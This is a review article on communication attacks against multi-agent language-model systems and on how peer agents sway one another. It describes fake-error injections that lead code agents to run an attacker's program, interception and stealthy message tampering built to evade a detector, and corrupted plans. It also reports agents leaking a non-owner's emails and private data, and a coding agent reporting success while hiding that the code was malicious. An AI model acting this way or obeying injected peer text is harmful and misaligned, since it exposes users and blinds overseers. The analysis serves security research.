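# Communication attacks on multi-agent systems of language models: compliance with peer agents and manipulation of preferences

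## What is a communication attack on a system of language-model agents?

A communication attack is an attempt to change what an AI agent does through the messages it receives from other agents, without altering its model or its own instructions. These attacks became possible when developers began letting agents work together. If an agent follows other agents' requests as readily as its user's, an attacker has a second way to influence it and may not need to break into any system.

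A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is such a model given a task and run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe an agent as a language model with a set of tools and a memory. The tools are programs that the model can call, such as a web search or an email client, and the memory stores earlier exchanges. An agent also has a system prompt, the text in which a developer gives the agent its role and rules.

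A multi-agent system consists of two or more LLM agents that exchange messages while they work, and each agent is a peer of the others. These systems are already in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, agents in the programming assistant Claude Code increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the manual for a beta feature of the GPT-5.6 models, describes a root agent that creates subagents, three of them active at once by default, and combines their results.

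Suppose a user wants to move an old program to a newer version of a software library. A research agent reads the library's documentation, forum posts and the project's files, but it cannot change anything. It works out what needs doing and asks a terminal agent, which can run commands on the user's computer but reads nothing from the web, to do it. This is a sensible division of labour, since the agent that reads strangers' text has no dangerous tools. But both the upgrade and the safety of the user's computer now depend on the message the research agent sends to the terminal agent.

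### What the receiving agent reads

The terminal agent's model receives a single stream of text. Software around the model divides that stream into messages and gives each a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's requests, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for whatever a program returned. A message from a peer has to go under one of these roles, and developers differ over which. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studied ideas that spread from agent to agent, put peers' messages in the user prompt under a line with the sender's name. In a variant, the agent received only a notice that a message had arrived and had to fetch it with a tool, so the message came back as a tool result.

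The slot a message arrives in sometimes depends on which agent called the other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines systems where a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools. The child treats the parent as its user, and the child's answer returns to the parent much as a tool's output would. A request from the research agent therefore has the standing of a user's message if the research agent called the terminal agent, but the same words arrive as a tool result if the terminal agent called the research agent for advice.

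The sender's name proves little in either case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a message format with fields for sender, receiver, type, time and content, but none for a signature. Its code prints the sender's name above the content in the receiver's prompt. In OpenAI's feature, the receiving agent likewise reads a few plain lines that give the message type, recipient, sender and payload. OpenAI's own servers carry and encrypt these messages, which should make the sender harder to forge. But even a truthful header identifies only the agent that sent the words, and the research agent may have copied them from a web page.

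A system could check messages before an agent acts on them. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists a component for this, called trust management, among the parts of a multi-agent system. According to the paper, most existing frameworks omit this component and let agents act directly on whatever they receive.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers faced a simpler version of this problem before agents worked in groups. A model that reads a web page may carry out a command it finds there. This is an example of prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect if the text is in content the model reads. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed a remedy called the instruction hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises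 it as a ranking by role, with system above user and user above tool. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. A command on a web page reaches the model in a tool result, so the model should follow the user's instructions if they conflict with it.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, state the rule more exactly. They use four ranks (system, user, conversation history, tool), and the agent should follow every instruction in its input except those that conflict with a higher-ranked one. An instruction conflicts if it breaks an explicit prohibition or goes beyond what the higher-ranked parties have authorised, so the agent should ignore a stray command in a document even if nobody thought to forbid it.

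None of these ranks is for a peer agent. In its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2024) listed five roles: platform, developer, user, assistant and tool. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has finer levels of authority but still no role for another agent. Tool messages have no authority, and the user role is for end users or "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A peer's request therefore has a user's authority if the developer inserts it as plain text in a user message, but none if it arrives through a tool. The manual for OpenAI's multi-agent feature specifies the header of a peer's message but not the message's rank.

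Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reserves the word "principal" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to. An agent that directs subagents counts as an operator or user for them, and it should treat what they send back only as information. An agent that negotiates for another person is not a principal, and Claude need not follow its instructions. These rules settle cases where one agent directs another or where two agents represent opposing parties. They help less when an orchestrator has started both the research agent and the terminal agent and told them to cooperate. Neither is the other's principal, yet the terminal agent can hardly do its job if it ignores the research agent's requests. Anthropic asks the model to use discernment when roles are ambiguous, and expects to issue more detailed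 guidance later.

In the meantime, developers fill the gap with a sentence or two in the system prompt. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) includes the prompts for its worker agents, which must complete the task that the lead agent delegates and stay within its scope. In one version, they must also treat other agents as collaborators whose work may provide "context, evidence, or constraints". Context and evidence are information, but a constraint is an instruction under Kariyappa and Suh's definition, which covers limits on behaviour as well as requests for action. The prompt therefore gives peers some authority but doesn't specify how much, so the model must decide. Zhang and colleagues argue that a few fixed roles cannot express such differences in authority, and propose letting developers assign a rank to each instruction.

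Even with a finer ranking, whether a message is an instruction can depend on the task. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is something to report, but if the user wants the emails answered, it implies a request to act. Likewise, a user who tells the terminal agent to carry out whatever the research agent finds necessary gives the research agent some of the user's authority, so the terminal agent does what the user asked when it obeys the research agent.

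### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can reach the terminal agent from several positions, which differ in what the attacker must control. The easiest position is outside the system. The attacker writes a document containing an instruction, and the research agent reads it and passes the instruction to the terminal agent under its own name. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with either agent. Security engineers have long called a program in the terminal agent's role a confused deputy, because it uses its rights on behalf of a party that lacks them.

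An interceptor reads or alters messages in the channel between agents. This can happen even when the documents are clean and both agents are working as intended. He et al. associate interception with systems whose agents run on different servers. It is much harder when all the agents run inside one provider's service.

The attacker may also control a member of the system. Ji and colleagues consider agents that a user installs from a third party and whose system prompts the user cannot see. Such an agent needs no dangerous tools itself if a peer has them. An agent that was harmless at first can also be compromised, and Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a single compromised subagent can spread malicious intent through a whole network by exploiting the trust between peers. How much a malicious member gains depends on the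 system's design. In OpenAI's feature, all agents share the same tools, so a malicious member gains little by getting a peer to act for it.

The last case is the counterpart, an agent that works openly for someone else, such as a seller's agent in a negotiation. A seller's agent that praises the seller's goods is doing its job, and the buyer's agent should expect it, so calling this an attack is a stretch. The term "attack" fits better when the counterpart lies or gets the other agent to act against its own user's instructions.

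These positions call for different protection. A cryptographic signature on each message would reveal an interceptor's changes, but it would not stop an attack through the outsider's document, because the research agent itself sends and signs the message.

Agents also influence one another when nobody is attacking. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents had to find a path through a small maze. Each saw a copy with half the cells hidden, and both had to agree on every move. The score measured how far they got toward the goal, with 1 for a complete solution. OpenAI's o3, paired with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, scored 0.77 when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when the weaker model did. In a sample exchange where the weaker model went first, o3 partly copied its partner's way of describing the maze and planned one step at a time, whereas with a copy of itself it laid out the whole map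 first. One exchange doesn't show that imitation caused the lower score. But the gap is large for a difference in who speaks first, so an experimenter who sees an agent change after a hostile message should check how much it would have changed after a harmless one.

### Compliance, preference and belief

A message can affect the target, the agent that an attacker or experimenter tries to influence, in three ways. The target may comply, as when the research agent asks the terminal agent to delete a folder and it does so, although it would still rate the deletion as a bad idea if asked. Its preference may change. For example, the terminal agent might by default choose the first of two libraries that would do the job, but pick the second after reading a message that praises it, even though the message doesn't ask it to switch. Or its belief may change, as when the research agent reports that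 nothing uses a certain folder any more and the terminal agent accepts this as true. Here, a preference is just what the agent picks or ranks first when free to choose, and a belief is just what it states as true when asked or relies on when it acts. The model's weights don't change, and the effect lasts only while the message, or some record of it, remains in the agent's input.

An observer who sees only the action often cannot tell these cases apart. The folder is gone in the first case and may well be gone in the third. An agent's action also does not always follow its stated reasoning. Kariyappa and Suh describe a test in which the system prompt forbade a model to include a certain access code in its answer, and the user asked for the system prompt rewritten as pseudocode. The model noted the ban in its written reasoning but included the code in its answer. The pressure came from a user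 rather than a peer, and written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model arrives at its output, but the example still gives reason not to infer a change of mind from a change of behaviour. To show that a preference or belief has changed, an experimenter has to ask about it separately, when the agent has no request from the peer left to obey.

The distinction matters even more for defence. The instruction hierarchy works against unwanted compliance because a peer's instruction competes with a higher one. It doesn't protect against a false report, which contains no competing instruction. Suppose the user asks for unused folders to be deleted, and the research agent wrongly lists the folder with the family photographs. The terminal agent deletes it on the user's authority, having treated the peer's message as information, as the rules for tool results require. Checking the folder's contents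 first would help the agent avoid this mistake.

### Flips, baselines and success rates

Researchers who study preferences often count flips, cases where an agent chooses a different option after a message than it chose without it. Models do not give the same answer every time, so this count is easy to misread. If an agent picks the second library in 30 per cent of runs with no message, two independent runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). An experimenter could mistakenly report a 42 per cent flip rate for a message that has no effect. Comparing with a baseline, the rate at which the behaviour occurs without the message, avoids this error. If the agent picks the second library in 30 per cent of runs without the message and 50 per cent with it, the message has added 20 percentage points.

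Security researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A baseline matters less when the goal is something an agent would almost never do unprompted, such as sending money to a stranger. But studies differ in what they count as an attempt, and the rate can vary widely with where the attack enters the system. He and colleagues tested two GPT-5-mini agents on simulated banking tasks, one planning and the other executing. Injected text aimed at a privacy leak succeeded in 87 per cent of cases when it entered with the user's task and in 96 per cent when it entered after execution. When it entered with the plan passed between the agents, it succeeded in 11 per cent of cases, and text aimed at harmful actions never succeeded there. The lowest figures are therefore for the handover between the agents, although He and colleagues take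 the high figures as evidence that the danger lies in interactions within the system. At the other two points, the results for privacy leaks and harmful actions are identical to the second decimal, so it would be unwise to count them as separate confirmations.

In the same experiment, the agents finished the user's own task in 84 to 90 per cent of cases while under attack. When the text was injected after execution, the attack and the user's task both succeeded at least 83 per cent of the time, if both rates cover the same runs. A user who checked only that the task was done would not have noticed the attack in those runs.

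## Does it matter who the sender is said to be?

An agent that refuses its user but obeys a peer may be responding to the sender's identity or to something else that usually changes with the sender, such as the wording of the request, the message role or the surrounding task. To isolate the effect of identity, an experimenter has to show the target the same content more than once and change only how the sender is described. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since the 1950s, and several groups have now adapted them for language models.

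### Seven peers who agree on a wrong answer

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after everyone else in the room, all in on the experiment, had named the wrong one. People gave the group's answer in about 32 per cent of trials. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) put language models in the same position, using 12 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks were Asch's line test redrawn in text, four sets of science and technical questions, and four sets of multi-step problems.

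Soffer and colleagues first had each model answer alone and kept only the questions it got right. They then asked those questions again in a fresh conversation, where the model also saw the answers of seven other participants. A script supplied these answers, which were all the same wrong letter with no argument. Conformity here is the share of trials in which the model switched to that wrong answer.

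Conformity was 13.3 per cent with unlabelled peers and rose to 17.4 per cent when each peer was labelled "AI assistant". With the label "human participant" it was 11.8 per cent, not significantly different from the unlabelled figure.

The unlabelled condition is an awkward baseline because its system prompt leaves out a sentence, included in the labelled conditions, that tells the model it is an AI assistant in a mixed group. Soffer and colleagues add that a model may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, in which case the human label would change little. Comparing the AI and human labels directly avoids both problems, since only the labels differ. The results for the two labels differ by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.4 to 7.8.

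The same experiment also divided peers in two other ways. In the first, the system prompt assigned the model to Group Blue, and the peers were either Blue or Green. In the second, the peers belonged either to the model's own family or to the GPT family. The table gives conformity as a percentage, first for models that answered at once and then for models that had to explain their reasoning before answering.

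| Label on the peers | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| AI assistant | 17.4 | 8.1 |
| Human participant | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| Model's own colour | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| Other colour | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Model's own family | 16.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT family | 6.9 | 4.7 |

The meaningless colours made a difference of 12.2 points, more than twice the difference between AI and human peers. Swapping blue and green barely changed the results. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 58 per cent when the wrong answer came from a person's own group and 8 per cent when it came from the other group.

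A preference for whoever the prompt describes as the model's own kind would explain all three comparisons, so they don't establish that models trust AI as such. Soffer and colleagues always told the model the truth about what it was, so the AI peers were also the peers that resembled it, and the prompt even called them "AI assistants like you". Telling some models that they were human participants would help to separate the two explanations, though it would also require those models to play a role.

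With reasoning, the models conformed less and the labels had smaller effects. The difference between AI and human peers fell to 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the colours still made a difference of 3.2 points. An agent that reasons before it acts is closer to this condition, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to how agents behave. But Soffer and colleagues point out that operators often limit reasoning to save money, and that a model's written reasoning may leave out a cue that affected its answer. The models are also small or old by current standards, and none is newer than early 2025.

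### A correct peer and a claimed credential

In Asch's experiment, conformity fell from 32 per cent to about 5.5 per cent when one other person gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues tested the same effect in models by having one of the seven peers answer correctly. When the peers had no labels, this made no difference on average (14.1 per cent against 13.3 per cent).

With labelled peers, the effect of one correct peer depended on its group. When six AI peers were wrong and a seventh was right, conformity barely changed. When the one correct peer was human, conformity rose from 17.4 to 20.0 per cent, so the model was more likely to adopt the wrong answer if a human had contradicted that answer. A correct peer of the other colour raised conformity more, from 16.4 to 22.5 per cent. A lone outsider may make the division between the groups more noticeable, but the experiment doesn't test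 this.

Soffer and colleagues warn on this basis that a human reviewer's objection could backfire among AI agents. The evidence is thin. The rise with a human dissenter is barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. When the models used reasoning, the effect reversed, and a human who gave the correct answer lowered conformity to an AI majority from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent.

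Claims about the peers' safety affected conformity more than claims about whether they were AIs. Soffer and colleagues also described the peers as having either passed or not passed a safety audit or safety training. When the prompt did not say whether the model itself had passed, conformity was 19.6 per cent with approved peers and 6.2 per cent with the others. Nobody had verified the label, and it has little to do with skill at logic puzzles. The researchers ran this test only without reasoning, but the results suggest that an attacker would gain more from calling a malicious agent "audited" than from pointing out that it is an AI.

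### Money, answers and requests

An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Vicuna and other models play the trust game from behavioural economics. The first player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, since the first player may get nothing back.

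Xie and colleagues told the first player that the second was a human in some games and an LLM agent in others, and most models sent more money to the player described as human. With a stake of $10, one version of Vicuna sent 40 cents more than in the unlabelled game when told the other player was human, and 84 cents less when told it was an agent.

The two studies may disagree only because they used different generations of models. Another possible explanation is that Xie and colleagues gave each agent a human persona, with a name, an age, a job and a background, because they wanted to know whether models can stand in for people in social science. An agent that plays a human may treat other humans as its own kind. If so, the agents in both experiments favoured those who resembled them, and the results differed because the agents were playing different characters. Neither group tested this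 explanation.

The experiments also measured different things. Sending money reflects generosity as well as trust. Xie and colleagues ran a version of the game in which the second player could return nothing, and GPT-4 still sent $6.30 on average, against $6.90 in the ordinary game, so most of what it sent had little to do with expecting a return. An agent might send more to a human because a human has more use for money, and still think an AI is more likely to be right about a logic puzzle.

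Whether a model adopts an answer depends mainly on how reliable the source seems, while whether it obeys a request depends on other things, such as the sender's right to make it and how much harm the action would do. In the earlier example of the software upgrade, the terminal agent may accept the research agent's account of a library without question and still refuse its request to delete a folder. It may also delete the folder for a user whose technical judgement it has good reason to doubt. So a difference of 5.6 points in the answers that models adopt doesn't imply an equal difference in the requests they obey.

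### Requests from above and below

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) came closer to testing obedience in their study of social rank, *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* They gave two agents the roles of a superior and a subordinate, such as a school principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. One agent then made a request from a collection of requests that models are supposed to refuse, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Another model judged whether the second agent complied.

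All six models complied more often when the requester had the higher rank. Compliance ranged from 5.2 to 8.1 per cent with a lower-ranking requester and from 7.4 to 11.5 per cent with a higher-ranking one. The difference within each model was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but is a relative increase of roughly 30 to 60 per cent.

Reversing the ranks changes the agent that answers as well as the one that asks, so a teacher answers in one condition and a principal in the other. Part of the difference may therefore come from how a model plays a teacher. The human annotators agreed with the judging model in only about four cases out of five. For two models, the difference also differs between the paper's tables: it is 3.4 points in one and 1.8 in another for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 2.1 and 1.1 for Llama 3.1 70B.

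An instruction also removed most of the effect in one model, GPT-5. When Vijjini and colleagues described the effect of rank and told the model not to show it, compliance fell to 0.2 per cent with a lower-ranking requester and 0.3 per cent with a higher-ranking one. The smaller open-weight models responded much less to the instruction. But GPT-5 became less compliant towards everyone, so the instruction may just have prompted it to refuse harmful requests.

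### Auditors under pressure

Besides rank, a sender's identity includes whether the sender belongs to the same organisation and whether they have something to gain. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tried to separate these factors. Wang gave a model the role of a senior associate at an audit firm and asked it to estimate a reserve in a client's accounts, such as the sum set aside for customers who will not pay. The client had always recorded less than the audit team expected. In one case, the client recorded $850,000 and the team expected about $1.95 million.

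After the model gave its estimate, it received a single message saying that someone considered the estimate too high or too low and asking it to reconsider. The message contained no new evidence, and its wording varied only in the direction and the named challenger. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm who was conducting an external quality review, or the client's chief financial officer. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and reasoning level. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

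Compared with a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate, the partner's challenge shifted the average significantly in nine settings, and the peer's and the outside reviewer's in seven each. After a correction for multiple tests, the peer's count falls to three and the reviewer's to six. The reviewer moved the model more than the peer did in three settings and significantly less in none. The chief financial officer was the least effective. When that officer called the estimate too high, lowering it would have brought it closer to the client's own figure, but none of the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in any trial.

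Wang concludes that the challenger's stake in the outcome matters and that membership of the firm doesn't. The evidence that membership doesn't matter is good. The evidence that a stake matters is weaker, because the chief financial officer is the only interested party in the experiment, and an external quality reviewer, unlike an ordinary outsider, has an official reason to question the estimate. The models may have been responding to whether it was the challenger's job to check the work.

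In a further test, Wang had the partner mention an upcoming promotion and the chief financial officer mention a vacancy at the client's company. Neither hint made the models more likely to change their estimates. The OpenAI and Anthropic models nearly always described the chief financial officer's hint as a threat to their independence, but they described the partner's hint that way far less often.

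These effects varied so much between models that an average would describe none of them well. A superior's challenge moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate further than the neutral request did, by 24 per cent of the gap between the client's figure and the team's, while a peer's challenge had no measurable effect. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the figures were 48 per cent for the partner, 44 for the outside reviewer and 23 for the peer. GPT-6 Astra never changed its estimate for the peer, the reviewer or the chief financial officer.

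All the challengers in this experiment have job titles, and the messages never describe any of them as an AI, so the results can't show whether a model gives special weight to another agent. They do suggest that an attacker need not pose as a team member, since an outsider with a plausible reason to comment did at least as well.

### Agents that serve strangers

Perhaps agents do what almost anyone asks, and peers have no special standing. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The team set up six agents with email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it, and the researchers tested what it would do for people other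 than its owner.

The agents did a great deal for people who were not their owners. Two of them ran commands and listed, created and transferred files for people their owners had never mentioned, even when the requests had no apparent purpose and did nothing for the owner. Another agent gave a non-owner, who claimed to be in a hurry, a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, and later the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. The agents sometimes refused. One declined to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

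If agents serve strangers this readily, a high rate of compliance with peers is weak evidence that agents trust peers more. An experimenter would have to show that an agent does more for a peer than for a stranger who makes the same request. Shapira and colleagues did not make that comparison. The strangers in their cases were human, and the researchers looked for examples of failure without trying to estimate how often it happens. Their cases make indiscriminate compliance plausible but don't show whether the agents would have done even more for a peer agent.

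Indiscriminate compliance couldn't explain why an agent refused its user but obeyed a peer, because an agent that obeyed everyone would obey its user too. One case suggests that it also matters how harmless a request looks. An agent refused when a non-owner asked directly for the social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The second request looked more harmless, although the requester again had no right to the information and the harm was at least as great.

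Requests between agents tend to look like routine steps in a job already under way, whereas a user's dangerous request may stand alone and be easier to recognize as dangerous. In a comparison between users and peers, an agent could therefore refuse the user and obey the peer without giving any weight to the peer's identity.

### How much the label explains

In most experiments that changed only the sender's label, the effect was small. Labelling the peers as AI instead of human changed how often models adopted a wrong answer by 5.6 percentage points, or by 0.8 points when the models reasoned first. Giving the sender a higher rank raised compliance with harmful requests by 2.0 to 3.7 points. Shifts of this size would turn a few refusals in a hundred into compliance, which is too few to make a model that reliably refuses start to reliably obey.

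Wang's larger effects show that a description of the sender can matter much more in some models. But those descriptions gave the sender a legitimate part in the work, and the models only had to revise an estimate, not do something dangerous. If an agent reliably refuses dangerous requests from its user but carries them out for a peer, most of that gap probably comes from what accompanies a peer's identity, such as the authority that the system prompt gives to peers or the routine look of their requests. This is an inference from similar cases, because none of these experimenters tested the same dangerous request attributed to an AI and then to a human or to no one. That comparison would directly measure how much of the gap comes from the label itself.

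## How does an attacker use messages between agents to cause harmful actions?

Most of the attacks researchers have demonstrated since 2025 work because a request from a peer agent looks routine. The attacker inserts a false report, an altered message or a corrupted plan into the system, and the agents carry out a harmful action by cooperating as they normally would.

### Instructions passed on as tasks

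The simplest attack needs only a malicious web page. In March 2025, researchers tried it on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. A user asks the system to read a page, and the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, sends a web agent to fetch it. The page contains a fake error message and a supposed fix that involves running the attacker's program. The web agent can't run programs, so it reports the error and the fix to the orchestrator, which assigns the fix to an agent that can run code. That agent complies because its job is to carry out the orchestrator's tasks, and nothing in the task shows that it came from an untrusted web page.

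The program would have given an outsider control of the computer, but the researchers had changed the code agent to stop just before running it. Systems that used GPT-4o reached that point in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Other models varied more, from 2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100 per cent for GPT-4o-mini in one version of AutoGen. Another page was designed to make CrewAI collect a user's personal details and send them to the attacker. This attack needed more steps, any of which could fail, and with GPT-4o it succeeded in 27 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent for the simpler attack.

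When the user asked outright for malicious code, the GPT-4o systems refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran any. This doesn't show that the agents trusted their peers more than the user, because the attack was also disguised as a fix for an error.

The researchers also tried three older prompt injections, which worked in at most 1 per cent of trials. The systems were the same, so the fake error must have succeeded because of how it was written. An error report gives the orchestrator a reason to act, whereas many older injections are open instructions to drop the task. The fake error might also work on a single agent with the same tools.

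However, dividing the work between agents defeated some refusals. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator told the coding agent to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the agent that reads files wrote one itself, with a note that nobody should run it. The agent that executes code ran it anyway. One agent's refusal protected the system only if the other agents learned of it and treated it as a reason to stop.

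In another run, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file in the same folder as the attack file. After finishing that task, the agents kept exploring the folder, found the attack file and ran the program.

### Altered messages

An attacker who can intercept messages doesn't have to rely on the agents to pass text along, as the author of a web page does. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called agent-in-the-middle, in which a language model intercepts the messages. The attacking model can read and change every message sent to one agent, the target, but it can't touch other messages or any agent's own instructions. It has information about the system's task, but not about how the agents connect or which models they use.

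Whenever a message for the target arrives, the attacking model assesses how much its last instruction advanced the attack and writes a new one suited to the target's role. The target acts on the instruction and then writes to its peers as usual. Because the target itself wrote the messages its peers receive, only a check on the messages going to the target would expose the tampering.

He, Lin and colleagues had the attacker try either to make the system refuse every request or to make it do something specific. In programming tasks, the specific goal was to add a function that lists the files on the user's computer. In multiple-choice tests, it was to move each answer four letters along, so that A became E. Success rates ranged from 41 to 99 per cent across all the tasks and arrangements. For the added function, the rate was always at least 73 per cent, probably because the requested program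 still worked and the other agents had little reason to object.

The arrangement of the agents mattered more when the attack produced a visibly wrong answer. The table shows attack success rates for biology questions in AutoGen, with GPT-4o as the default model. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In an open discussion, three agents speak in a fixed order and a judge draws the conclusion. In a tree, pairs of lower agents report to two upper agents, who decide the answer together.

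| Arrangement and target | Altered answer (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, second of three agents | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Open discussion, second speaker | 43.9 | 94.9 |
| Open discussion, third speaker | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| Tree, lower agent | 40.7 | 93.7 |
| Tree, upper agent | 67.4 | 97.3 |

He, Lin and colleagues conclude that agents resist better when they can discuss a message with one another. This is true when the attacker targets the second speaker, because another agent can still challenge that speaker's claims. When the attacker targets the third speaker, an open discussion does no better than a chain. An honest agent speaking after the target seems to protect the system, so an attacker who can choose the target will pick one that no honest agent speaks after. Discussion also did little to prevent refusals, perhaps because it is easier to persuade agents to do nothing than to agree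 on an answer that isn't among the options.

More persuasive wording made the attack more successful, as earlier research had found for malicious members of a debate. In the open discussion, the altered answer succeeded in 13.6 per cent of cases with the least persuasive instructions and 43.9 per cent with the most persuasive, which included claims of expertise, evidence and a refusal to negotiate. He, Lin and colleagues report that a stronger attacking model does better, but they are inconsistent about which model produced the 43.9 per cent figure. Their tables also swap some of the results for trees and open discussions in Camel, a second framework.

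They then attacked two ready-made systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and the product officer, but it succeeded 45 to 69 per cent of the time through the technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev sets the goal and output of each phase, and only the technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding, so the chief executive had no opportunity to act on an instruction about code.

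In all these experiments, the researchers gave the attacker access to the messages without breaking into a network. The success rates therefore measure what an interceptor could do after gaining access, but not how likely anyone is to gain it.

### Small changes over many rounds

An agent that suddenly insists on an odd request may alert anyone monitoring the messages. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, criticise agent-in-the-middle for this and for relying on people to write instructions for each task. Their attacker instead makes small changes to messages over several rounds of conversation. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and watches them for a long time, which is more access than He, Lin and colleagues assumed.

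Yan and colleagues define the attacker's aim as lowering the quality of the system's work as much as possible while getting every altered message past a detector. The detector is a language model that checks whether a message fits its sender, relates to the task and contains anything suspicious.

Yan and colleagues train the attacking model using tree search, a method also used in chess programs, which tries out sequences of moves and spends more effort on the promising ones. Each move is a change to one agent's messages, and a second model estimates how much harm it does. When two moves from the same position differ clearly in value, the attacking model is trained to prefer the better one. They report that this teaches the model to choose a harmful goal that suits the task, divide that goal into steps, and leave messages alone when a change would be too risky, all of which an untrained model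 does poorly.

Each altered message must also stay close to the original. Software turns both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and wording, and rejects the change if the lists differ too much. Yan and colleagues report that the attack still has a high success rate and is harder to detect than earlier attacks.

An attacker can do great damage by changing very little of a message. In the earlier example of the unused folders, an attacker could replace a single name in the research agent's list. The message would still fit its sender and the task, and it would contain no suspicious instruction. A detector that reads only the message could not catch the error, because finding it requires comparing the list with the folders.

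### A corrupted plan

Many systems have a planner, an agent that turns the user's goal into a list of steps for other agents to carry out. An attacker who misleads the planner can affect all of those steps. In *PlanFlip*, Yuhang Wang (2026) tested this in a system with a planner, an executor that carries out the steps, and a reviewer that checks the plan and the results against the user's goal. The attacker's text arrives in a document or tool result that the planner reads. It looks like background to the job, such as a compliance requirement, but it replaces the goal, reorders the priorities, supplies false facts or redefines the planner's role. The executor never sees this text and follows the plan it receives from the planner.

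Wang ran 3,479 trials with nine models on four tasks: writing a financial report, giving medical information, helping with code and planning a trip. All three agents in a trial used the same model. Wang reports that GPT-5 was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 68 per cent. Wang concludes that more capable models are easier to attack because they follow instructions better.

The success rate doesn't support this conclusion. Wang counts an attack as successful when the reviewer judges that the plan has drifted from the goal or become unsafe. GPT-5's reviewer therefore flagged 68 per cent of the attacked plans, which is bad for an attacker. Wang also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the steps of each plan differed from those of a plan made without the attack. GPT-5 scored between 0.52 and 0.57, depending on the attack. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.45 and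 0.77, yet their reviewers flagged at most 5 per cent of plans under any attack. GPT-5's planner doesn't seem easier to mislead than theirs, and its reviewer was much better at noticing when a plan had gone wrong.

Wang's main claim, based on the low figures for GPT-4o and Llama, is that a reviewer can't catch an attack on a planner that uses the same model. Wang calls this a correlated-agent blind spot, because whatever misleads the model as planner also misleads it as reviewer. To check that the attacks had done damage, Wang had two other models score how well the plans served the user's goal. Plans made without an attack scored 1.0. Attacked plans that the reviewer had passed scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. The reviewers had therefore missed some damage, although the plans still largely served the goal.

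It is much less clear that the reviewers missed the attack because they shared the planner's model. GPT-5's reviewer also shared its planner's model, yet it flagged most of the attacked plans. Wang describes both judges as independent of the models under attack, but one judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which was one of those models. The two judges agreed closely, so Llama apparently marked down plans as a judge that it had passed as a reviewer. If so, the reviewer's instructions, or the executor's output that the reviewer also had to read, may matter more than the model.

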